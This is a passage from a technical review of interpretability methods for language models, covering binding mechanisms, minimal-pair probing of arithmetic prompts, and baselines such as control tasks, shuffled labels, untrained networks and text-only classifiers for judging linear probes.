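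Dai and colleagues point out that order and binding ID are interchangeable when each entity has one attribute. To separate them, they wrote texts in which the objects and boxes were unrelated, such as one in which the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". A code that marks bound pairs should disappear in these texts, but the positions of objects and boxes along the direction remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original texts. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, and the model uses that order for binding when there is something to bind. The evidence comes only from activations at the question, so it doesn't show how the model encodes order when it first reads the text.

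### Multiple choice and the order of the letters

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which binding IDs did not explain the model's behavior. They gave Tulu 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, two labelled options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the activations at the end of each option with those from a text with the letters swapped. Both texts had the same tokens at those positions and the same order of options, so the replacement would not have changed the binding IDs. Yet it almost completely switched the model's answers. The activation at "Negative" must have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

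Ordinary multiple-choice questions also conceal the difference between an option's letter and its position in the list, because the letters always run A, B, C, D. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on science questions to predict the correct option from activations recorded after the model had read all four options. They then shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place, and tested the probes without retraining them.

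At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the correct option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes in the late layers identified the new letter but not the position. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B therefore seem to choose a position first and convert it to a letter later. With the letters in their usual order, a probe would have scored well at both points, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the model chose a letter as soon as it finished reading the options.

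### Three mechanisms for retrieving an answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger ask whether an order code is enough for longer lists. They compare three ways a model could find what Tim loves in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea".

- **Positional.** The model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair, carries the number 4 to the end of the question, and retrieves the drink from the fourth pair.
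- **Lexical.** The model carries the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever is paired with it.
- **Reflexive.** The model carries a pointer to the word "tea" itself and follows it back to that word.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary, though it sounds circular, because the model processes words in order. To answer "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism would have to search for a name whose activation contains "tea". Tim's activation can't contain it, because the model computes that activation before it reaches "tea". The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", then retrieve and follow that pointer when the question mentions tea.

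All three mechanisms give the right answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore used a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the activation at the end of this question into the model's run on the original text, where the question was about Tim. Each mechanism would then give a different answer.

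| If the copied activation carries | the model looks in the original text for | and answers |
|---|---|---|
| a position | the second pair | jam |
| the name in the question | Ann's pair | ale |
| a pointer to the answer | the word "pie" | pie |
| nothing relevant | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

A text needs at least four pairs for the three mechanisms to predict answers that differ from each other and from the answer the model would have given anyway. With two pairs, at least two of the mechanisms must predict the same answer, whatever second text the researchers choose. With three pairs, the mechanisms can all predict different answers, but one of those will be the answer the model would have given anyway.

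New names can conceal mechanisms too. When the researchers changed the second text so that its name or pointer had no match in the original, the model relied on position alone. An experimenter who used new names and foods in every text would have seen only the positional mechanism.

To check whether the copied activation contained the answer "pie" or a pointer to it, the researchers used a second text in which the answer was "cod", a word absent from the original. Copying the activation from this text didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. So at the earlier layer the activation held a pointer, and the original text had no "cod" for it to point to.

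### What longer lists revealed

The study covered nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten binding tasks. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The lists had up to 20 groups of two or three entities.

Position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the start and end of a list. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the one that position indicated. For these middle groups, the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, the reflexive mechanism dominated when it came first, and both contributed when it came in between.

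A list of 20 groups is also a longer text, so length could have caused the change. The researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as the 20-group texts, and the results stayed close to those for unpadded lists, so the number of entities was the main cause. The pattern also held across 12 different phrasings for the groups. Length did matter with 10,000 tokens of filler, when the lexical mechanism weakened and position provided almost no information about the first half of the list apart from its first group.

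To combine the mechanisms, the researchers gave each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

The groups indicated by position, name and pointer are p, l and r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle of the list. Square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with the group. We convert the scores into probabilities to predict how often the model will choose each group.

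The paper reports that these predictions agree 95% with the model's own probabilities. This figure measures the similarity between two distributions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), not the share of answers the formula predicts. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 runs for each combination of p, l and r, which removes much of the variation between texts. The 95% figure is for Gemma 2 2B on one task, but Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

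The paper compares 0.95 with 0.44 for the view that models use only position, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. But the 0.44 comes from assuming that position picks out exactly one group. With the bell curve, position alone averages 0.76, while exact position combined with the other two mechanisms scores about 0.85. So the earlier account was wrong both to leave out two mechanisms and to treat an imprecise signal as exact.

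Neither error would have been visible in texts with two or three entities, where position is precise and works well. Dai and colleagues also criticise earlier binding research for relying on short contexts, though their own grid study uses texts with only three entities.

Later research supports the idea that models use more than one mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate subspaces for order and for lexical identity in the vectors that attention heads compare. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of copying test to texts with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images relied on a mechanism the paper classifies as symbolic.

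The training data can also determine whether a binding code develops at all. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should continue with "tall". Swapping the binding vectors switched the answer in 100% of cases when any token could fill any role. The figure fell to 44% when each token always had the same role in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five words. These sequences contain just two pairs, so, as in the early binding studies, an order number and an abstract label would give the same result.

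### A digit that probes could not read

The binding studies used texts that were too simple to separate the mechanisms. A probe can also miss information because the texts are too varied. To test whether a model computes intermediate results internally, researchers often probe the last token of the prompt. If the probe fails, they may conclude that the model hasn't computed the result.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested this inference on a digit that is copied from the question and so needs no computation. Merin turned 77 arithmetic word problems into families of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number, which ran from 0 to 9. Any two prompts in a family form a minimal pair, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from that digit.

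An ordinary probe received the activation from one prompt at a time. A minimal-pair probe received the same activation after Merin subtracted the average for its family. Merin tested both probes on questions they were not trained on. The models were two standard Qwen models and two versions of Ouro, a "looped" model that passes its activations through the same layers up to four times. The table gives the probes' accuracy, where chance is 0.10.

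| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe, trained on the same families | Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | Best ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

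Even 0.52 overstates the ordinary probe's performance. It comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a layer Merin chose using the test questions, and no other layer tested in that model exceeded 0.29.

### Why subtracting the average reveals the digit

Suppose the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the question, c(q), and a part that depends on the digit, s(d):

h(q,d) = c(q) + s(d)

The average over the family's ten digits is c(q) + s̄, where s̄ is the average of the digit parts and is the same for every question. Subtracting it leaves

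h(q,d) − average = s(d) − s̄

and the question has disappeared.

The effect appears even with a single direction and two digits. Suppose the digit 3 contributes −1 and the digit 8 contributes +1, while one question contributes 12 and another −7.

| | Digit 3 | Digit 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question contributing 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Question contributing −7 | −8 | −6 | −7 |

No threshold separates the two digits, because one 3 has the value 11 and one 8 has the value −6. After we subtract each question's average, every 3 has the value −1 and every 8 has the value +1, so a threshold of zero separates them.

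If the questions' contributions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best threshold on the original values is right only 54% of the time, however many questions we use to set it. A real probe has thousands of directions and can do better by using some of them to estimate and cancel the question's contribution. More training questions help with this, which is why the scores in the table rise. But a new question can differ from the training questions in new ways. The last doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 to the score on questions from the original collection.

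Merin's measurements fit this explanation. In Ouro 1.4B, the ten prompts in a family varied only 5% to 7% as much as different questions did. The variance between questions along the digit's directions was also 6 to 12 times the average in that model and 15 to 24 times the average in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Replacing the digit with a random word changed the Qwen activations along directions with similarly high variance, but the change was larger, and an ordinary probe could identify the word 24% to 74% of the time. The main problem in Qwen is therefore that the digit's effect is small.

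The subtraction doesn't guarantee a good score. If the model encoded the digit differently in each question, s(d) would depend on q, and a probe trained on some questions would fail on others. The high scores therefore show that the model uses a common code for the digit across different questions. This goes beyond the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, which implies only that ten different prompts will give ten different activations.

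We can't use the minimal-pair probe to find out which digit a new prompt contains. To subtract the family average, we would have to find the number in the prompt, write the other nine versions and run the model on all of them, so we would already know the digit. Using a single alternative version recovers much of the accuracy, between 0.65 and 0.90 in the four models, but that also requires editing the prompt. The method tests whether the digit is present at the last token, but the model may have no use for it there. The model receives only one version of each prompt, and it can still get the digit from the digit's own position, where an ordinary probe reads it perfectly.

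The result also depends on how varied the prompts are. In bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe on Ouro 1.4B read the last digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. These prompts differ only in their numbers, so little other variation obscures the digits. Varied questions protect against confounds, but they can also make a weak signal harder to read than it would be in a narrow template.

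### From copied inputs to computed values

Merin's results also weaken the evidence that successful probes provide. In Ouro 1.4B, Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a park. At the end of the prompt, the minimal-pair probe decoded the number's last digit with 96% to 100% accuracy and a colour word in the same sentence with 99% to 100%. Every token that Merin varied left a readable trace. A probe that decodes a + b at the last token may therefore be combining traces of a and b, even if the model never computed the sum.

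This is certain to work for the plain sum. If the activations contain one code for a and another for b, a linear regression can weight each by its value and predict a + b perfectly. Merin therefore probes remainders, such as the last digit of a + b, which a weighted sum of the two codes can't easily produce.

To measure how much copies alone can explain, Merin trains the same probe on the digits, each encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its value. The resulting accuracy is the copy ceiling, and only accuracy above it is evidence that the model has combined the numbers. In bare additions where all pairs of last digits are equally common, the ceiling for the last digit of the sum is 10%, or chance, because knowing one of the numbers doesn't help predict it. A probe on Ouro 1.4B scored 71% just before the answer began.

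Results from a second set of prompts cast doubt on this apparently strong evidence of addition. For remainders after division by 5, the probe scored 0.37 above the ceiling on a + b and 0.46 above it on a − b, even though the prompt did not require subtraction. The activations apparently contained a general mixture of the two numbers, from which a probe could extract many combinations.

### The operation swap and its first failure

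To distinguish computation from mixing, Merin wrote each word problem in two versions. In one, a friend gives Maya b more stickers, so the first step is a + b. In the other, the friend takes b stickers away, and the first step is a − b. If the model computes the first step, the easier combination to read should change with the wording. The test uses the advantage of the required combination in each version:

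D₊ = score(a + b) − score(a − b), in addition problems  
D₋ = score(a − b) − score(a + b), in subtraction problems  
I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

If differences were generally easier to read, D₊ would fall and D₋ would rise by the same amount, so the effect would cancel out of I.

The test originally used probe accuracy as the score. In Ouro 1.4B, D₊ was 0.124 and D₋ was 0.189, so I was 0.157, above the threshold of 0.05 that Merin had set in advance. But the test failed when Merin tried it on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5 7B wrote out an intermediate result before its final answer and got it right in 91% of prompts. The model must have had the information needed to produce the intermediate result one token before writing it, yet I was only 0.017 at that point.

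The activations identified each pair of numbers so clearly that a probe could read four random functions of the pair with 99% to 100% accuracy. It could read a + b and a − b just as well, so accuracy was at its limit and there was almost no difference for the test to detect. The original test could also suggest a computed result where there was none. When Merin generated artificial activations that contained a general mixture and no computed result, the test gave I = 0.14, close to Ouro's 0.157.

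The revised test measures a share of variance instead of accuracy. It first removes the part of the activations that copies of the inputs can predict. It then groups the activations by the value of a + b or a − b and measures how much of the remaining variation lies between the group averages. A probe may decode a random function perfectly even when that function explains little of this variation, so the score doesn't reach a limit the way accuracy does.

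Merin requires I to be at least 30% of the average share for the required combination. None of 420 new artificial mixtures met this threshold. In two real cases where a model was about to write a result, the figures were 65% in Qwen2.5 7B and 48% in Mistral 7B. The Mistral case replaced a planned one with a smaller Qwen model, which made too many errors.

When Merin applied the revised test to Ouro just before the last digit of its answer, it gave these shares of variance:

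| | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Addition problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Subtraction problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

These rounded figures give I = (0.002 + 0.007)/2 = 0.0045 and an average share of 0.007 for the required combination. The ratio is 64%, so Ouro passes, although the required combination explains less than 1% of the remaining variation.

Even this doesn't prove that Ouro computed the first step. The addition problems ask for a + b − c, so a + b equals the answer plus c. A model that found the answer another way and still had a copy of c would have the same information. Merin acknowledges that no probe label can separate the two explanations, because a + b and the answer plus c are the same function of the digits. The revised test also doesn't show whether the model uses the value. In small models trained for the purpose, the test gave a positive result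 at every tested position after the model had computed an intermediate value, including positions where the value had no effect on the answer.

### When a null result is informative

A probe's failure to find information is evidence that the information is absent only if the probe would have found it had it been there. Merin's study began with a search for intermediate results and, as a check, also probed for the last digit of the largest number in the question. The probe scored 40.8% on this check, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common digit. Since it couldn't recover a digit printed in the prompt, its failure to find an intermediate result was not evidence that the result was absent.

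The check has to use the same token position and equally varied prompts, and it should cover more than one value. In a 2026 study, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute intermediate results only while writing out their reasoning, partly because a probe on the prompt scored below 90%. Merin repeated the probe in Qwen2.5 7B and also tested it on two numbers copied from the prompt. At the last token, the probe decoded one with 99.8% accuracy and the other with 59%. Minimal pairs showed that the second number was present too, so a 90% threshold would have wrongly classified it as absent.

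Minimal pairs are a stronger test of absence because they remove the variation between questions. If they also fail, the model probably doesn't encode the property in a way that is shared across questions, though it could still encode it differently in each. It is also unknown whether ordinary probes miss computed values in language models as badly as they miss copied digits. In Merin's small models, ordinary probes read a computed value almost as well as minimal pairs did, but those prompts contained only the numbers and some filler.

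Testing a claim about mechanisms requires texts on which those mechanisms can produce different answers. Finding only a positional mechanism in two-entity texts is not evidence against a lexical one.

The most useful null results come with an estimate of how strong a signal they rule out. Merin used the revised operation swap to look for a running total in Ouro at the end of the sentence that introduces b, before the model had read c, and didn't find one. Merin then added running totals of different strengths to artificial activations built to match that position. The test began to detect them at a value of I between 0.002 and 0.0045, depending on the type of mixture. The signal near the end of Ouro's answer was about 0.0045, so the test would probably have detected a running total that strong, but it could have missed a much weaker one.

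## Baselines that separate the probe, the text and the trained model

Merin's copy ceiling compares a probe's score with the score possible from copied digits alone. Most probing studies use more general baselines that each replace one part of the experiment. Arbitrary labels test the probe, random weights test what training contributed, and a classifier given only the words tests the dataset. Any of these baselines can leave a template confound undetected, depending on how researchers build the baseline.

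### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a text. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined

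selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The activations, the probe and the training procedure stay the same. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

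The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and it learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects on this basis that if the activations make words easy to identify, a high control score isn't necessarily due to the probe.

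### Shuffled labels and template cues

As a simpler control, many studies shuffle the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorts the evidence available to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was 69% to 91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels and doesn't simply separate arbitrary classes.

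No probe can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, so this control could only have failed if test data had leaked into training. Hewitt and Liang's control is different because it gives the probe a rule to memorise.

Shuffling also destroys the link between a template cue and the label. With the single template "[person] was born in [city] and works in [city]", a probe that reads only word order scores 100% on the real labels and 50% on shuffled ones. Its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible, and would be just as high in a model with no concept of a birthplace. Yet the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

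A better control preserves the cue the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took activations from a model's written reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer directly. The probe predicted which activations would lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting their position.

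To measure how much of the probes' score came from position, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between the activations and the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 on the real labels and 0.552 on the shuffled ones, so position explains little of the score. In another control, the researchers gave all activations at the same position the same random label. AUROC was 0.615, so the probes could distinguish positions to some extent.

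We can apply both kinds of shuffling to the two-feature model from the first section, whose activations carry a noisy birthplace concept and an exact word-order cue.

| Birthplace first | Probe accuracy | Selectivity, labels shuffled across all cities | Selectivity, labels shuffled within each place in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 34 | 34 |
| 75% | 87% | 37 | 12 |
| 90% | 91% | 41 | 1 |
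| 95% | 95% | 45 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 0 |

The concept is equally strong in every row, yet ordinary selectivity rises as the confound gets worse. Shuffling labels within each position reveals the problem. With a single template, every first city is a birthplace, so shuffling the labels of first cities changes nothing and the control probe also scores 100%. But researchers have to know which cue to preserve.

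Ordinary shuffling is still useful for small datasets, such as the 16 prompt pairs used for one evaluation-awareness probe, because it shows how high a probe can score by luck.

### Untrained networks

An untrained baseline keeps the texts, the labels and the architecture but gives the network random weights. This removes everything the model learned but leaves the template in place, and random layers still pass on much of the information about words and their order.

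The results of Kutluozen and colleagues, whose random network allowed a probe to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly, follow from a general argument about random features:

1. Each unit in a random network computes a different non-linear function of the input.
2. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those functions.
3. With enough different functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a curve.
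4. A wide enough network will therefore let a linear probe read a property that no part of the network learned to represent.

The argument doesn't give a minimum width, so Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a vision model with 768-dimensional activations, on drawings of people and animals. A probe predicted the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88 in the trained model and 0.33 in a random one. A better-chosen penalty on the probe's weights raised the random model's score to 0.66. Training clearly helped, but much of the score was available without it. All their pretrained models are vision models, so these results don't show how large the effect is in language models.

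*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides evidence from language models. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. To test a probe, the paper compares it with probes on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

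The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, as the paper points out. Much of it is already in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and survives random layers.

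It matters which weights researchers randomise. To test probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, the paper randomised the layers of Pythia 160M but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and after passing through the random layers they still gave about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better, although the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Most of the location information that the probes decoded was therefore present before the model had processed any context. Randomising the embeddings too would have hidden this, because it would have erased what they had learned.

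Untrained versions of newer models also carry some signal. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual activation dimensions for interpretable features. Untrained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored 0.60 to 0.68, while the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 (chance is 0.5). The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

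If an untrained network matches the trained one, the probe's score is no evidence of learning. If the trained network scores higher, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have improved the model's encoding of the cue. Models with rotary position embeddings, for example, have to build a readable position code in their layers. A trained network could therefore beat an untrained one at predicting the relation index just by counting attributes better.

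### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues add a measure that runs the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the labels from the activations. Reverse predictivity is the R² for predicting the activations from the labels:

R²(reverse) = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its best linear prediction from the labels, and h̄ is the average activation. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the labels account for.

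Reverse predictivity can distinguish between networks on which an ordinary probe performs equally well. In the simulation, the probe still reached an R² of 1.000 when the network was trained without a penalty on large weights, but reverse predictivity fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

Intermediate scores need to be compared with the maximum possible score, because a few labels can't explain all the variance in activations that vary in many directions. With r independent labels, the maximum is the share of variance in the r strongest principal components. On one set of drawings, DINOv3 scored 0.21 out of a possible 0.61, or 35% of the maximum, while its random version reached 5%.

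A low score doesn't show that a property is absent or unimportant. The digit that Merin decoded with minimal pairs, for example, accounted for very little of the variation between prompts. And a high score can come from a template confound. In the two-feature model with a cue strength of γ = 5, the label accounts for 4% of the variance (1/27) when half the prompts put the birthplace first. With a single template, it accounts for 96% (26/27) because the label also predicts word order. The figure is also 96% (25/26) if the model has only noise in place of a birthplace concept.

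### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline predicts the labels from the texts without using the language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes the usual method, TF-IDF. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts, and a logistic regression learns to predict the label from the list. The study also tried pairs of adjacent words, prompt length alone, and sequences of three to five characters, which worked best.

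A near-perfect score from a vocabulary-only baseline shows that word choice is enough to predict the labels, so a probe's high score on the same data is not evidence that the probe detects anything more. The baseline's score doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary or that the model lacks the concept. If every flattering answer in a dataset began with "Great question", both the baseline and the probe could score highly even if the model had an excellent representation of flattery.

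In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using word counts detected Gemma 3 12B's sycophantic answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.97. The activation probes for Gemma scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than word counts, and the paper acknowledges that they may partly rely on wording. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.03 to 0.08, from which the paper infers that the activations hold some structure "not recoverable from text alone".

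Activations can't contain more information than the full text the model has read. The gap between the probe and the word-count baseline shows that the probe used something missing from the word counts of the answers. That could be sycophancy, but it could also be word order or the user's question.

In the birthplace example, both cities are in the same prompt, so the two labels have identical word counts and a word-count baseline scores 50%, while a probe that uses word order scores 100%. A useful text-only baseline would record each city's place in the sentence and the verb before it. The layout probes used earlier to check the grid study are baselines of this type.

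Text-only baselines also need enough training data, because a baseline trained on too little makes the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count baseline detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000. For sentiment, the baseline scored 0.83 and a probe on activations scored 0.97. The paper attributes this gap to phrases such as "not bad", which word counts misread.

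A probe's lead over a text baseline is more convincing when the wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities that a user's query requires and tested the probes on 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count baseline by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the label. They also beat a classifier given sentence embeddings from another trained model. This second baseline is harder to beat, but a tie with it would not have indicated that the probes relied on surface cues, because the other model might also represent the required capabilities.

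An average over classes can hide a confound in one of them. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the type of each step in a model's reasoning. The probes beat a word-count baseline overall in all three models. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, where the baseline did slightly better. Models tend to express that step in stock phrases.

### What activations add to a baseline

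*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model if and only if it beats both the most common label and a text-only classifier. A probe can pass this test because of a template confound, as the birthplace example shows. The rule also compares the baselines with the probe's score at its best layer, which will be inflated unless researchers choose that layer on separate data.

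The rule can also reject genuine evidence, because a probe may be less accurate than the baseline overall and still decode information the baseline lacks. Suppose two tags are equally common, 90% of words have only one possible tag, and the rest have either tag equally often. A baseline that uses only the word's identity is right 95% of the time. If the activations encode the tags of only the ambiguous words, a probe on those activations is right 55% of the time, 40 points below the baseline, even though it correctly tags every word whose tag depends on context.

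Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline's information to both classifiers. With B for the baseline features and h for the activation, they measure

score(B and h) − score(B)

In the example, the combined probe is right every time, so the activations add 5 points.

Conditional probing changed a published conclusion about ELMo. Subtracting the baseline's score had suggested that the first layer contained 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between layers was of information already present in the word embeddings. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, part-of-speech information from context also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

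For templated data, B should contain the suspected cues. If B is a city's position in the sentence, conditional probing and shuffling within each position both give 34 points for the two-feature model when half the prompts put the birthplace first, and zero when all of them do. For the grid study's full twelve-attribute texts, B would contain the attribute's position in the text and the sentence number. These already predict both indices perfectly, so the activations can't add anything, and researchers would need different texts.

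A positive result means that activations help a probe of the chosen type, usually linear. They might help because they encode the concept, encode a cue missing from B, or put a cue from B into a form a linear probe can use.

### Constant guesses

The simplest baseline ignores the input and always gives the same answer. A constant guess scores 0 on R² and 0.5 on AUROC, so those metrics have this comparison built in, but accuracy and precision don't.

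An informal experiment posted online in August 2026 used activations from Qwen2.5 1.5B to predict facts such as a person's native language, and accepted a prediction only if related facts in a separate database supported it. All 55 accepted predictions about native languages were correct. A follow-up guessed "French" for everyone. The database check accepted 63 of those guesses, and 56 of them (88.9%) were correct. The original method still did better, but most of its apparent precision came from the check and the number of French speakers in the data.

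After excluding very common answers, the experimenter extracted 696 facts, compared with 32 when the subjects were mismatched and 1 with a random direction. In a sample of 400 facts, only 107 could be checked against outside sources, and about 91% of those 107 were correct. The method seems to extract some real information, but the evidence comes from one small model.

The same experimenter also looked for single neurons associated with programming idioms. Neurons passed the test for all 13 idioms when compared with 500 random directions. But a baseline needs as many attempts as the method it is testing, and the search had covered about 396,000 candidates. With equally many random directions, the neurons' advantage largely disappeared.

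### Several baselines in one study

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) combined shuffled labels, selectivity and a text-only classifier, and tested transfer between templates. Gemma 3 4B wrote 270 introductions to research articles, using 45 templates and six personas, three British and three Chinese. A probe on the average activation of the generated text identified the persona's nationality with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 49.9% with shuffled labels and 37.1% for a word-count classifier. The paper concludes that the signal is "not reducible to prompt wording or lexical overlap".

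These baselines don't rule out prompt wording as a confound. The word-count classifier was given only the generated text, while the activations also depended on the prompt, which specified the nationality. Merin found that irrelevant words in a prompt can be decoded at later tokens, so the probe may have been decoding "British" or "Chinese" from the prompt. A classifier given the prompt would have exposed this problem.

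The 37.1% is also suspicious, because random guessing would give 50%. It probably comes from how the study divided the texts. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts on the same topic. With one British text held out for testing, the training set tends to contain more Chinese than British texts on that topic, so a classifier that relies on topic words will mislabel the held-out text. Keeping all texts from a template in the same split would avoid this.

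*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shuffled labels, a classifier based on character sequences, and a test that compressed each activation to 64 random combinations of its numbers. The compressed activations still come from the trained model, so this test measures how much information survives in fewer dimensions. Unlike an untrained baseline, it does not measure what training contributed.

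Another informal post from August 2026 used a more complete set of baselines. The experimenter gave Qwen2.5 1.5B about 4,000 simulated login sessions and probed for the state of the account, such as "logged in" or "locked", which the text never mentioned. The probe was 88.6% accurate, compared with 76.9% for a text-only classifier and 20% for always guessing the most common state. The probe was much less accurate on an untrained version of the model.

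Some sessions contained the same events in different orders and ended in different states. On these, no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%, but the probe scored 80.8%. This comparison is stronger than the one with word counts because the 60.4% limit applies to every method that ignores order, however well trained.

The experimenter also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning a random label to each phrasing of the session instead of to each word. Probes on early layers learned these labels well, which suggested that their high scores on the real task came partly from memorising templates. The experimenter therefore reported results from layer 18, although layer 4 had given the highest accuracy.

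### Which errors each baseline exposes

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | Error it can expose | Template confounds that pass through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | Activations, probe | Real labels | Memorisation of words by the probe | Word order, layout, format |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Activations, probe | Real labels | Leaked test data, luck in small samples | All |
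| Labels shuffled within each value of a cue | Activations, probe, link between cue and label | Other links to the label | Reliance on that cue | Cues the researcher didn't list |
| Random label for each phrasing | Activations, probe | Real labels | Memorisation of templates | Cues shared by all phrasings |
| Untrained network | Text, labels, architecture | Learned weights | Credit to training for what random layers pass on | Cues that training makes easier to read |
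| Reverse predictivity | Activations, labels | Nothing (reverses the prediction) | A readable property that accounts for little variance | Strong cues that match the label |
| Word counts | Text, labels | Activations, word order | Labels that the vocabulary gives away | Word order, layout |
| Conditional probing | Activations, listed cues | Credit for what those cues predict | A score that the listed cues explain | Cues missing from the list |
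| Constant guess | Labels | All input | A score that comes from common answers | All |

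## Varied templates and held-out patterns

A baseline helps only if the researcher has thought of the right cue. Testing a probe on texts that differ from its training data doesn't require identifying the cue in advance. If the probe works as well as before when the wording changes, it wasn't relying on the old wording. How much researchers can conclude from such a result depends on what was new in the test.

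### Five kinds of held-out data

Researchers often say they tested a probe on "held-out" data, but the term can refer to tests of very different strength. The table describes five such tests for a probe that detects birthplaces.

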